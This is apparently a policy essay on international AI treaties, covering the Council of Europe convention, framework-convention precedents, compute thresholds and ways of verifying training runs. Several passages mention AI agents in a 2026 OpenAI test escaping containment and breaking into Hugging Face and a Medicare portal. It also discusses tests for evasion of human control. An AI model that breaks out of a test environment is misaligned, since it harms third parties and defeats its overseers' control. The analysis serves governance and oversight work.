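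The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have measures on transparency, oversight, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, and must ensure that people whose rights an AI system violates have a remedy. Article 16, the provision closest to frontier safety, requires each party to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, taking into account how severe and probable the effects are. These measures must include testing before first use "where appropriate". Each party must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

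The Council of Europe's AI convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other private activity, Article 3 only requires a party to "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's own rules or by taking "other appropriate measures". During the negotiations, the United States wanted to leave companies out unless a state chose to include them. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the negotiating setting affected how the convention covers public and private actors.

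Each party must declare which option it takes. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and duties to private actors. The EU will do so through its AI Act, for companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any. A company may therefore face detailed duties in one member country and hardly any in another, even though both governments are complying with the treaty.

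**Security, defence and research.** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's July test of an unreleased prototype would probably have been exempt as research at first. Once the agents could reach other people's computers, a lawyer could argue that the test threatened privacy and was no longer exempt. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, praises the treaty's flexible, technology-neutral principles but expects the exemptions for security and for most private activity to limit its effect.

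A Conference of the Parties will oversee the convention. Every party must report to the conference within two years of joining and regularly after that. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article about the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, points out that the conference will be neither a court nor an authority that can impose sanctions. It could still interpret the treaty and develop common expectations of what good regulation involves. If two parties disagree, they must seek to settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful means that they both accept.

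By late October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then deposited its ratification in Chișinău, Moldova, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

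The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 other member states that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the treaty then enters into force on the first day of the next month. For example, if the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

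Portfolio gives two explanations for the delay. Some governments need parliamentary votes, legal reviews or new laws before they can ratify. Some may also be wary of the conference, because its interpretations could gradually limit what they can decide at home while their competitors stay outside. The EU found ratification easier because it already had the AI Act. *Regulating AI from Europe* (Presno Linera and Meuwese, 2025) notes that the Act and the convention were completed at almost the same time. Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now mostly lets governments express support. The description is fair, since a signatory gets credit for supporting the first AI treaty without yet having to change anything.

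The convention contains almost nothing specific to catastrophic risk. It does not mention loss of control, AI-assisted biological weapons, the theft of model weights or capability thresholds, and it does not require states to warn one another about accidents. A government could use Article 16 against such dangers, because an event that killed many people would violate the right to life. But the article focuses on a system's "context and intended use", which suits software for selecting job applicants better than a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. The convention would need much more specific duties to serve as a safety treaty.

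China has not signed the treaty. According to LexBlog, any state can join with unanimous approval, so a single government could keep China out. A treaty devoted to democracy and the rule of law is also an unlikely place for an agreement between the United States and China.

### How framework conventions worked for ozone and climate

In a framework convention, states agree on aims and institutions first and leave the detailed duties to later protocols. This lets them start before they agree on everything. The method has worked very well for the ozone layer but much less well for the climate.

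In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They had failed to agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying ozone, so the convention mostly provided for research and information sharing. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments could take up the new evidence in talks already under way, and in September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. It entered into force on 1 January 1989.

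The Montreal Protocol was designed to be easy to tighten. For substances it already covers, a two-thirds majority that meets certain further conditions can speed up the reductions, and the decision binds every party without another round of ratifications. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out at first. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to pay for developing countries' transition, and China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and every state eventually joined.

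The climate convention of 1992 started in a similar way, with general duties and yearly meetings. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added emission limits for industrialised countries but did not enter into force until 2005. The United States never ratified it, and China, as a developing country, had no limit under it. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1992.

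The ozone and climate efforts both had a framework in which to negotiate, so the framework cannot explain why the ozone effort did so much better. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes, while fossil fuels powered most of the world economy. Frontier AI, like CFCs, has only a few producers. But as in the climate case, a lot of money is at stake, and nobody sells a safe substitute that works as well as a frontier model. Measurements of ozone loss over Antarctica also convinced governments more quickly than the present evidence on loss of control of AI is likely to.

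Instead of naming the states that must join, a treaty can require ratification by states that account for a set share of the relevant activity, as the two protocols did. To enter into force, the Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the gases. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the Kyoto Protocol could not take effect without Russia, which delayed ratifying until late 2004.

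An AI treaty could use the same kind of rule by counting notable models. On the UN scientific panel's figures for 2025, the United States accounts for about 55 per cent of these models, China for 33 per cent and all other countries together for 12 per cent. A two-thirds threshold could not be met without the United States, which would therefore have a veto. China would not have one, because the threshold could be met without it, by less than one percentage point, if every other country with a notable model ratified. If neither country joined, the treaty could cover no more than 12 per cent of notable models. Counting models also gives a modest system the same weight as the most dangerous one, so negotiators might prefer to count computing power.

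### Proposals for a framework convention on AI

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, compare a framework convention with separate treaties on separate AI problems. They criticize many proposals for new AI institutions for borrowing from existing bodies by loose analogy and neglecting the design of the treaty itself. They think a framework convention may be the most workable and suitable option, but warn that it could be as ineffective as many earlier ones if it contains only broad principles. They therefore propose a hybrid that has a wide scope but also sets specific duties from the start on issues where states already agree.

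Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, offer a more ambitious plan. Their convention would have three aims: to share the benefits of AI, to reduce its global risks, and to make legitimate decisions about its future. States would negotiate a protocol on public safety at the same time, and it would sort AI systems into four levels of risk:

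1. Low-risk systems need no coordinated international rules.
2. Higher-risk systems need a licence under common safety standards.
3. Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run very high-risk systems.
4. Nobody may develop systems of extreme risk until sufficient safety measures exist.

A core group of states could adopt the protocol early, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues want it to apply to every country eventually. The plan deals with catastrophic risk much more directly than the Council of Europe's convention does. However, its third level would require American and Chinese companies to hand their most advanced work to a shared laboratory, which neither government seems likely to accept now.

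At the UN on 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that states should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan thought it too late to call for a halt to AI development, because of great-power rivalry and the money involved. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and perhaps an institution to set common technical standards. President Erdogan of Türkiye also called for a common legal framework. Balakrishnan raised the convention only as an option, so governments do not yet have a draft to accept or reject.

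The main attraction of a framework is speed, since governments that disagree about thresholds can still agree to share research, hold yearly meetings and warn one another about accidents. A broad convention can also offer something to countries that care more about access to AI than about loss of control. The danger is that governments stop there. A leader can sign a convention of principles, claim to have acted on AI, and then resist every protocol. The UN already has a yearly dialogue and a scientific panel, so a convention that added only another meeting would change little.

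The ozone timetable may also be too slow for AI. Almost four years passed between the adoption of the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol taking effect. AI can change a lot in that time. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT four years before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The hybrid is the best of these designs because it does not depend entirely on a protocol that may never be adopted. It could begin with duties to warn other states of serious accidents and to protect unpublished model weights, which would also be the safest start for a Security Council resolution. The treaty could also let a large majority of parties update its technical annexes for all of them, as the Montreal Protocol does with its schedules, so that a new test method would not need another vote in every parliament.

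### What governments want

The United States is the main opponent of a global treaty. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Donald Trump, in his speech to the Assembly, rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He promised to encourage the technology instead of restraining it, but said his government would watch it closely. A global licensing agency would plainly be such a scheme, but an agreement between two governments to report accidents probably would not, and his administration has since begun to work on such an agreement.

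China prefers to govern AI through the United Nations. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussions within the UN on an international AI institution and opposed exclusive groups of states. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. The preference suits China's interests because developing countries have a large majority in the Assembly and many of them share its objections to American export controls. But the preference has limits, since in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a new body rather than an existing part of the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai. China's support for UN talks also does not mean it is offering to let foreigners inspect its laboratories.

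The United States and China have made some progress. They held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi visited the United States in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reports in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

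This dialogue is the most promising contact between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, but it does not oblige either side to agree to anything. A communication channel also works only if both sides use it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If a treaty required states to report serious AI incidents, a state that stayed silent would be breaking international law, though the treaty could not guarantee that reports were honest.

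Developing countries have wanted the UN to treat AI largely as a matter of development. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that they pressed for talks on capacity, access and inclusion, especially after the pandemic set back their progress. She sees growing but very recent agreement that states also need to discuss safety and risk management. Their leaders' concerns vary. At the UN, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused technology companies of running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the organisation.

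These countries have some bargaining power because a universal treaty needs their votes. They could reasonably ask for computing power, training and affordable access in return for accepting safety rules, as China and India obtained a fund before they joined the Montreal Protocol. Cass-Beggs and colleagues illustrate the gap by noting that 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 per cent in Europe. They argue that states will more easily promise to share the gains from AI before those gains arrive, when nobody knows how much the promise will cost.

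### The case against an AI safety treaty

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, make a forthright case that the United States should refuse binding limits. They have no objection to dialogue between governments. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The United States leads in AI, and its security depends partly on that lead.
2. States with different values cannot agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, and a treaty that limited AI systems could also limit free speech.
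3. Nobody could check compliance without deep access to models, data and code, which states and companies are unlikely to grant.
4. Authoritarian states would cheat.
5. A treaty would therefore slow the United States while its rivals caught up.

They also doubt the danger itself, and cite research that AI is unlikely to create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats.

Differing values are a serious obstacle to ambitious AI treaties but a much smaller one to modest treaties. People in Texas and Shanghai may never agree on how a chatbot should discuss politics, but their governments could agree that an AI agent should not escape from a hacking test into a hospital's computers. The United States and the Soviet Union signed missile treaties despite deep political disagreements.

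The free speech objection is even weaker. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the US Supreme Court held that an international agreement cannot override the Constitution's protections. The American reservation to the Covenant shows how a government can make this limit clear to its treaty partners.

The claim that such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" is too strong, although authoritarian states have sometimes cheated. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 provided for inspections, and under it the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. It collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. Authoritarian states do sometimes keep treaties they dislike, particularly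 when the other side can check, but they may also break them decades later.

McBride and Thierer's best argument is about verification. Missile silos are large and visible from space, whereas a training run looks from outside like any other work in a data centre. If inspectors could not detect an illegal training run, the United States would have good reason to reject a cap on training. The argument is weaker against a duty to report accidents, because a rival gains little by hiding an accident and reporting one would not reduce US capabilities.

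Their doubts about the danger are also harder to defend now. They wrote in January 2025, about 18 months before the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal showed that an American company can lose control of its own agents during tests. Anyone making the argument from leadership would have to explain why a country cannot keep its lead while containing its agents securely. A careless accident could reduce the United States' lead more than a month of better testing would.

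### Two states, a small group or everyone

The choice of members determines much of what a treaty can contain.

| | Bilateral deal | Treaty of the main AI powers | Treaty of all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of notable models in 2025 | About 88% if both comply | Nearly all | All, if everybody joins |
| Likely speed | Months, if it needs no new law | Probably a few years | Often a decade or more |
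| Realistic first duty | To warn each other of serious incidents | To contain dangerous tests and protect weights | To share information and help countries build capacity |
| Main weakness | Other countries have no rights under it | It looks like a cartel to those outside | Reluctant states can weaken or delay it |

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a useful precedent for a bilateral deal. Each country agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and raise the risk of war. The agreement was binding, took effect on signature, and needed no Senate vote. The United States and China could make a very similar agreement about AI agents that enter computers in the other country. But Australia could not have relied on such a deal after the Medicare break-in, because it would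 not have been a party.

At the other extreme, a treaty of all states would have the most legitimacy and could give every country that could be harmed a right to be warned. It would also take the longest to make. States began negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1973 and adopted it in 1982, and it came into force in 1994.

A small group of states can agree on a treaty faster and then invite others to join. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks, after years of failed talks on a wider ban. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The treaty needed only their three ratifications and entered into force that October, and more than 100 other states have joined it. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and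 China until 1980.

This is probably the best model for AI, with the incident channel between the United States and China as a starting point. The founding group would need both countries and should include others that host frontier developers, such as France and the United Kingdom. It might also need the places that make advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of them but is not a UN member and cannot join most treaties as a state, so it would need a special arrangement. There is a precedent in the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined as a customs territory.

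The group should open the treaty to every state from the start and entitle new members to accident warnings and help with testing. Otherwise, developing countries would have good reason to see it as a club whose members want to keep the technology to themselves. The American position rules out most of this for now, but a treaty limited to containment and warnings would be much harder to describe as a globalist scheme than a world AI agency would.

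## Standards, verification and the institution to run them

Even a treaty that only required states to contain dangerous tests and warn other states of accidents would need a way to detect violations. Inspectors cannot measure "safe AI", so before drafters can make safety a duty, they have to decide what the rule covers, the threshold at which it applies, what it requires, and what evidence will show compliance.

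A rule can apply to chips, to training runs (the computations that produce a model), to finished models, or to deployment, meaning the use of a model by customers or staff. Each option leaves gaps. OpenAI had already trained the models that broke into Hugging Face during its test in July 2026, so a duty to report training runs would not have made the test safer. A duty that applied only on public release would not have covered the research prototype that carried out most of the break-in. To prevent such accidents, drafters have to regulate what developers do with a model before anyone outside the company uses it.

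### Redrafting "test models before release"

Governments and companies often promise to test models before release. The table turns that promise into a duty over six drafts, each closing a gap in the one before. The figures are only illustrations.

| Draft | Wording | What a developer or its government could still answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies should test models before release. | "Should" creates no duty. |
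| 2 | Each party shall require developers in its territory to test models before release. | A short trial by one employee is a test, and the text does not specify which models need one. |
| 3 | The duty covers every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, counting all later training. | The model is experimental or for internal use, so there has been no release. |
| 4 | The test must come before anyone uses the model outside a contained test, including the developer's own staff. | The company did test it, for spelling and arithmetic. |
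| 5 | The test must cover cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and evasion of human control, by the methods in Annex A and with the containment in Annex B. | The company did all this, but the results are confidential. |
| 6 | At least 30 days before that use, the party shall send the treaty's register a report signed by an accredited outside evaluator, and it shall let inspectors see the test logs. | Very little, if the model is in use and the register holds no report. |

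Google used the loophole in the third draft in 2025, when it called its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. The sixth draft also changes who has to act, because it requires the government itself to send the report. Under the earlier drafts, a government could pass a testing law and claim it had done its part even if a company ignored the law. Under the sixth, a missing report is the government's own breach, and a claimant can prove it without any knowledge of AI.

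The sixth draft still has a large gap, because it does not require anyone to act on a bad result. A company could release a model a month after reporting that it helps amateurs make pathogens. To prevent that, the treaty would need a second threshold, which is much harder to write than the first.

### Computing power or capability

Most proposals set the first threshold by the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the number before training starts. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large runs need visible infrastructure, governments can restrict access to the chips, and anyone with the records can count the operations. But Ansari also points out that the laws using such thresholds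 have relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check.

The number of operations used in training is only a rough guide to danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Further training can improve a finished model, typically with less than 1 per cent of the original computation, and a model can also do better if it spends more computation on each answer. A developer can use a large model to teach a smaller one that falls below the threshold. The third draft's phrase about later training deals with only one of these problems. The parties to a treaty would therefore have to revise the threshold often. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) presents an early draft that draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and would have the parties meet at least once a year to review the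 threshold.

A capability threshold would address the danger directly, but tests of capability are not yet good enough to be a treaty's only basis. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that small changes to the wording of a question can significantly alter a model's score, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. It also cites the researcher Luca Righetti's observation that a model that cannot answer hard questions about biology is probably no help to a would-be terrorist, but one that can answer them may still not help an amateur in a laboratory. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince a sceptical minister, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with the model get further than those without it. Such trials are slow and expensive, so a government could hardly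 demand one for every new version of a model.

The practical approach is to use both thresholds in order. The number of operations determines which models need a serious test, and the test result determines whether the developer may continue. If the threshold for operations is set at the wrong level, some models are tested unnecessarily or a few dangerous ones escape testing, but no model is banned on the number of operations alone.

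### Two treaty designs

Scholefield and colleagues follow this order in their conditional AI safety treaty, which restricts development only if certain conditions arise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers believe that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, has written a much stricter draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets it out article by article.

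| | Conditional AI safety treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A number of operations that national AI safety institutes set and revise | 10^22 operations, above which a run needs reporting and approval |
| Limit | No fixed ceiling, but a pause if an institute finds an unacceptable risk | A ban on new training above 10^24 operations and on further training of older models above 10^23 |
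| Chips | Sellers and cloud companies report sales and use | Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared, monitored site |
| Research | No ban | A ban on research that advances towards superintelligence |
| Overseer | A network of national institutes, with states enforcing the rules | A council of the United States and China, above a technical body |

Under the conditional treaty, institutes would examine a model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and how it handles risk. Such audits would have suited OpenAI's July test quite well, because an auditor could have asked, long before any release, how the company contained its agents. The treaty would also apply to military models, which would make it much harder to negotiate.

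The paper's weakness is that it is inconsistent about who decides to pause development. The abstract gives the institutes that authority, but the list of provisions makes states responsible for the pause. If the British institute judged an American model too dangerous, the network could halt its development under the first version, while under the second the US government could disagree and let the work continue. The paper also leaves the threshold to the institutes, so a government could not know, when signing, how many of its companies the treaty would cover.

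The MIRI draft is far more definite. Before a training run above 10^22 operations, the developer's government would report the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site. The run could use only methods on an approved list. Governments would have 120 days to move their large chip clusters into declared sites. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. A breach of most of these rules would be easy to prove legally.

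But the ban would stop most of the industry. By the draft's figures, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for this. They defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale danger begins, and they suggest reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building measures. The case for the ban depends on their view that developers are not on track to make superhuman AI safe. A government that finds this view too pessimistic could adopt the registers and notice periods without the ban.

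A second difficulty is the council, which would start with two members, the United States and China, each able to veto the technical body's decisions. The third article has the council approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another party suspects, and make its proactive decisions by consensus. Either country could therefore apparently block an inspection of its own site.

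### What a large training run looks like from outside

Whether anyone could detect a secret training run depends mostly on how many chips it needs. Suppose a run takes 10^26 operations and each chip performs an effective 4 × 10^14 operations per second. That is about 40 per cent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The run would then take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, which is equivalent to about 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

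A site with that many chips would draw roughly 29 megawatts, by the rule of thumb that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what data centres look like from above. At 10 megawatts, a data centre needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which would look odd beside an ordinary building of its size. At one megawatt, it can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits into a shipping container. In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

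The same calculation for other proposed thresholds shows how quickly the evidence disappears.

| Operations | Where the number appears | Chips for a 100-day run | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | A ban in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare | 290,000 | 290 MW |
| 10^26 | Reporting under a US order of 2023, since revoked | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 10^25 | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act | 2,900 | 2.9 MW |
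| 10^24 | The ban on new training in the MIRI draft | 290 | 290 kW |
| 10^23 | The ban on further training in the MIRI draft | 29 | 29 kW |
| 10^22 | Monitoring in the MIRI draft | 3 | 3 kW |
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil's threshold | 1, for only 29 days | 1 kW |

Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10^26 operations but would be almost useless for one of 10^24. This is why the MIRI draft has to control every cluster above 16 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at top speed would reach 10^22 operations in about a week. At the more realistic speed used here, they would take 18 days, and a banned run of 10^24 would take almost five years. Further training of an older model would pass its limit of 10^23 in about six months. The cluster rule therefore protects the ban on new models much better than the ban on improving old ones.

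Even the 10^26 limit will become harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 29,000 chips 100 days to train would need about 9,600 chips in a year, 3,200 in two years and 1,100 in three. The training cluster would drop below the 10-megawatt line after the first year. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation.

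Training for longer has a similar effect, since about 7,900 chips could do the original run in a year. A developer might also divide the work among several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, using computers on different continents connected over the ordinary internet. These models are small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the method can scale to frontier models. If it can, inspectors will learn much less from finding any one building.

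Efficiency gains are a much bigger problem for a treaty that aims to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger than for one that aims to find the leading developers. Governments could probably go on finding them for years, because the largest training runs have been growing quickly. But every year more people are able to cross a fixed level of danger, and they need less equipment to do it.

### Ways of checking compliance

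Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed, give inspectors two tasks, which are to check that a state's declared work is what the state claims and that it is not doing other work in secret. A method that is excellent for the first task can be useless for the second. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey many of the same methods, assuming that governments as capable as those of the United States and China will try to cheat. The table's readiness column largely follows Ansari's ratings of 20 hardware-related measures.

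| Method | What it can detect | How intrusive | How ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Contradictions between what developers, cloud companies and chip sellers report | Low to moderate | Usable now |
| Site inspections | Missing chips, undeclared equipment, badly contained tests | High | Usable now, with access and trained staff |
| Chip tracking | Chips that disappear between the factory and a declared site | Low, if it shows only a rough location | Registers and simple location checks soon |
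| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Low | Usable now for large sites |
| Monitors attached to chips or networks | Work that differs from the declaration | High, unless the device keeps secrets | Needs research |
| Features inside chips | Forbidden work on each chip | High, especially with remote shutdown | Up to 4 years to develop, then about 4 to spread |
| Staff interviews | Secret projects and false accounts | High for the people concerned | Usable now |
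| Whistleblower programmes | Almost any breach that employees know about | Low until somebody reports | Usable now, where the law protects them |

**Declarations and inspections.** Declarations are useful mainly because inspectors can check those of different companies against each other. If a chip seller reports 30,000 chips and the buyer declares 20,000, an inspector knows what to ask. In the simplest inspection that Scher and Thiergart describe, international staff visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could begin these inspections at once. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. This is true but politically difficult, because most of the least intrusive methods still need years of work.

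**Chip tracking.** Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the parts for them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines for the most advanced kind of chip printing, and three companies make the fast memory. A treaty body could therefore record new chips as they leave the factory. It could later check a chip's location by having a server send it a coded question and timing the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. Such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to one estimate that Ansari cites. The system works only as long as nobody can extract the secret key with which the chip signs its answers.

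Existing chips are a bigger problem than new ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably have innocent owners whom more work would identify. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, still expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, more than 30 times the number in the 10^26 example. They conclude that a state could deliberately hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They acknowledge that their figure for the smallest site satellites can reliably find comes from a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

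States could test some of these checks before they have a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls as a trial, since the US government already wants to know where its chips go. It lists video inspections of data centres as relatively established, and short-notice requests for a buyer to return a particular chip as a new idea. China is unlikely to welcome a system that began as a way to enforce restrictions against it, so a treaty would need to apply the same checks to American sites.

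Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what the chips are being used for. The data centre records every job, and the inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust. They then work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden run. The site in the earlier example has 2.9 million chip-days available. If inspectors can account for 90 per cent of them, the remaining tenth is still enough for a run of 10^25 operations. To rule out a run of 10^24, they would have to account for more than 99 per cent. A lower threshold therefore requires inspectors to account for more of the chip time as well as to search more widely.

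The rerunning is a serious obstacle because no computing centre yet exists that both American and Chinese officials would trust with their companies' code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world instead of relying on the chips' own reports. The recordings would provide raw evidence for later checks but would not reveal computers that a state has not declared.

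Another approach attaches a sealed, secure processor to each AI chip to record or limit its work. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for testing in under two years and could fit existing chips. Ansari is more cautious and quotes the designers' admission that early versions may have to compromise on security. His caution seems right for a treaty between rivals, because a device that deters a company may not stop a government with its own chip laboratories. He proposes making sure that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find, which is a more realistic aim than making hardware impossible to tamper with.

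Some designs also allow an outside authority to switch chips off. Many governments would see this as giving a foreign power control over their economy. Requiring several countries to approve each shutdown would only partly reassure them.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so a secret project would have to recruit from a fairly small group. Interviewers can look for inconsistencies in employees' accounts, and a protected channel lets employees report what they have seen. Baker and colleagues warn that interviews can fail if interviewees lie well, and that the success of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Engineers are also much less likely to use a hotline in a country that imprisons informants.

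For a treaty on containment and accident warnings, however, these older methods may be the most important. OpenAI's staff noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and no satellite or chip counter would have revealed it. An inspector could have examined the test environment and its logs, and an employee with a legal right to contact the treaty body could have reported the signs before July. McBride and Thierer were right that a cap on training would require deep access to models, data and code. Under a containment treaty, inspectors would need to see how a laboratory isolates its tests and what its agents did during them, but not the training data or most of the code.

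### What the nuclear and chemical inspectorates offer

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Its inspectors compare each facility's records with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. An AI inspectorate could copy much of this routine because chips have serial numbers, come from a few factories and are expensive enough that owners keep track of them.

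The comparison with nuclear material fails in other respects. Enriched uranium leaves physical traces, but a finished training run leaves none outside the computers that did it. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so nothing goes missing as it would if uranium were stolen. The computing power needed to train a model of a given capability also falls by about two-thirds every year, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. A register of chips can therefore show who is able to train a dangerous model, but not who already has one.

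The IAEA's full inspections also cover the wrong states for this purpose. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them only in countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States and China open some civilian sites voluntarily. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with these two countries because they are the strongest powers, but they have little experience of accepting the terms the IAEA imposes on others. Their experience with chemical weapons inspections is more relevant.

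The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) applies the same basic rules to all its members, including the United States, China and Russia, and it inspects private chemical plants. Under its treaty, a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain widely used chemicals must be declared, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes is open to inspection. Drafters of an AI agreement could likewise require a simple report from developers above a certain number of computing operations and allow visits only above a higher number. OPCW inspectors and plant managers also negotiate how much of a site to show, so that a company can protect trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

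The chemical weapons treaty has a better rule for inspecting suspicious sites than the MIRI draft appears to have. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours, so the suspected state cannot block it alone. But no member has ever used the procedure, probably because a false accusation would embarrass the accuser and even a correct one might come too late. An AI treaty would be better if it made short-notice visits routine, so that requesting one did not amount to an accusation.

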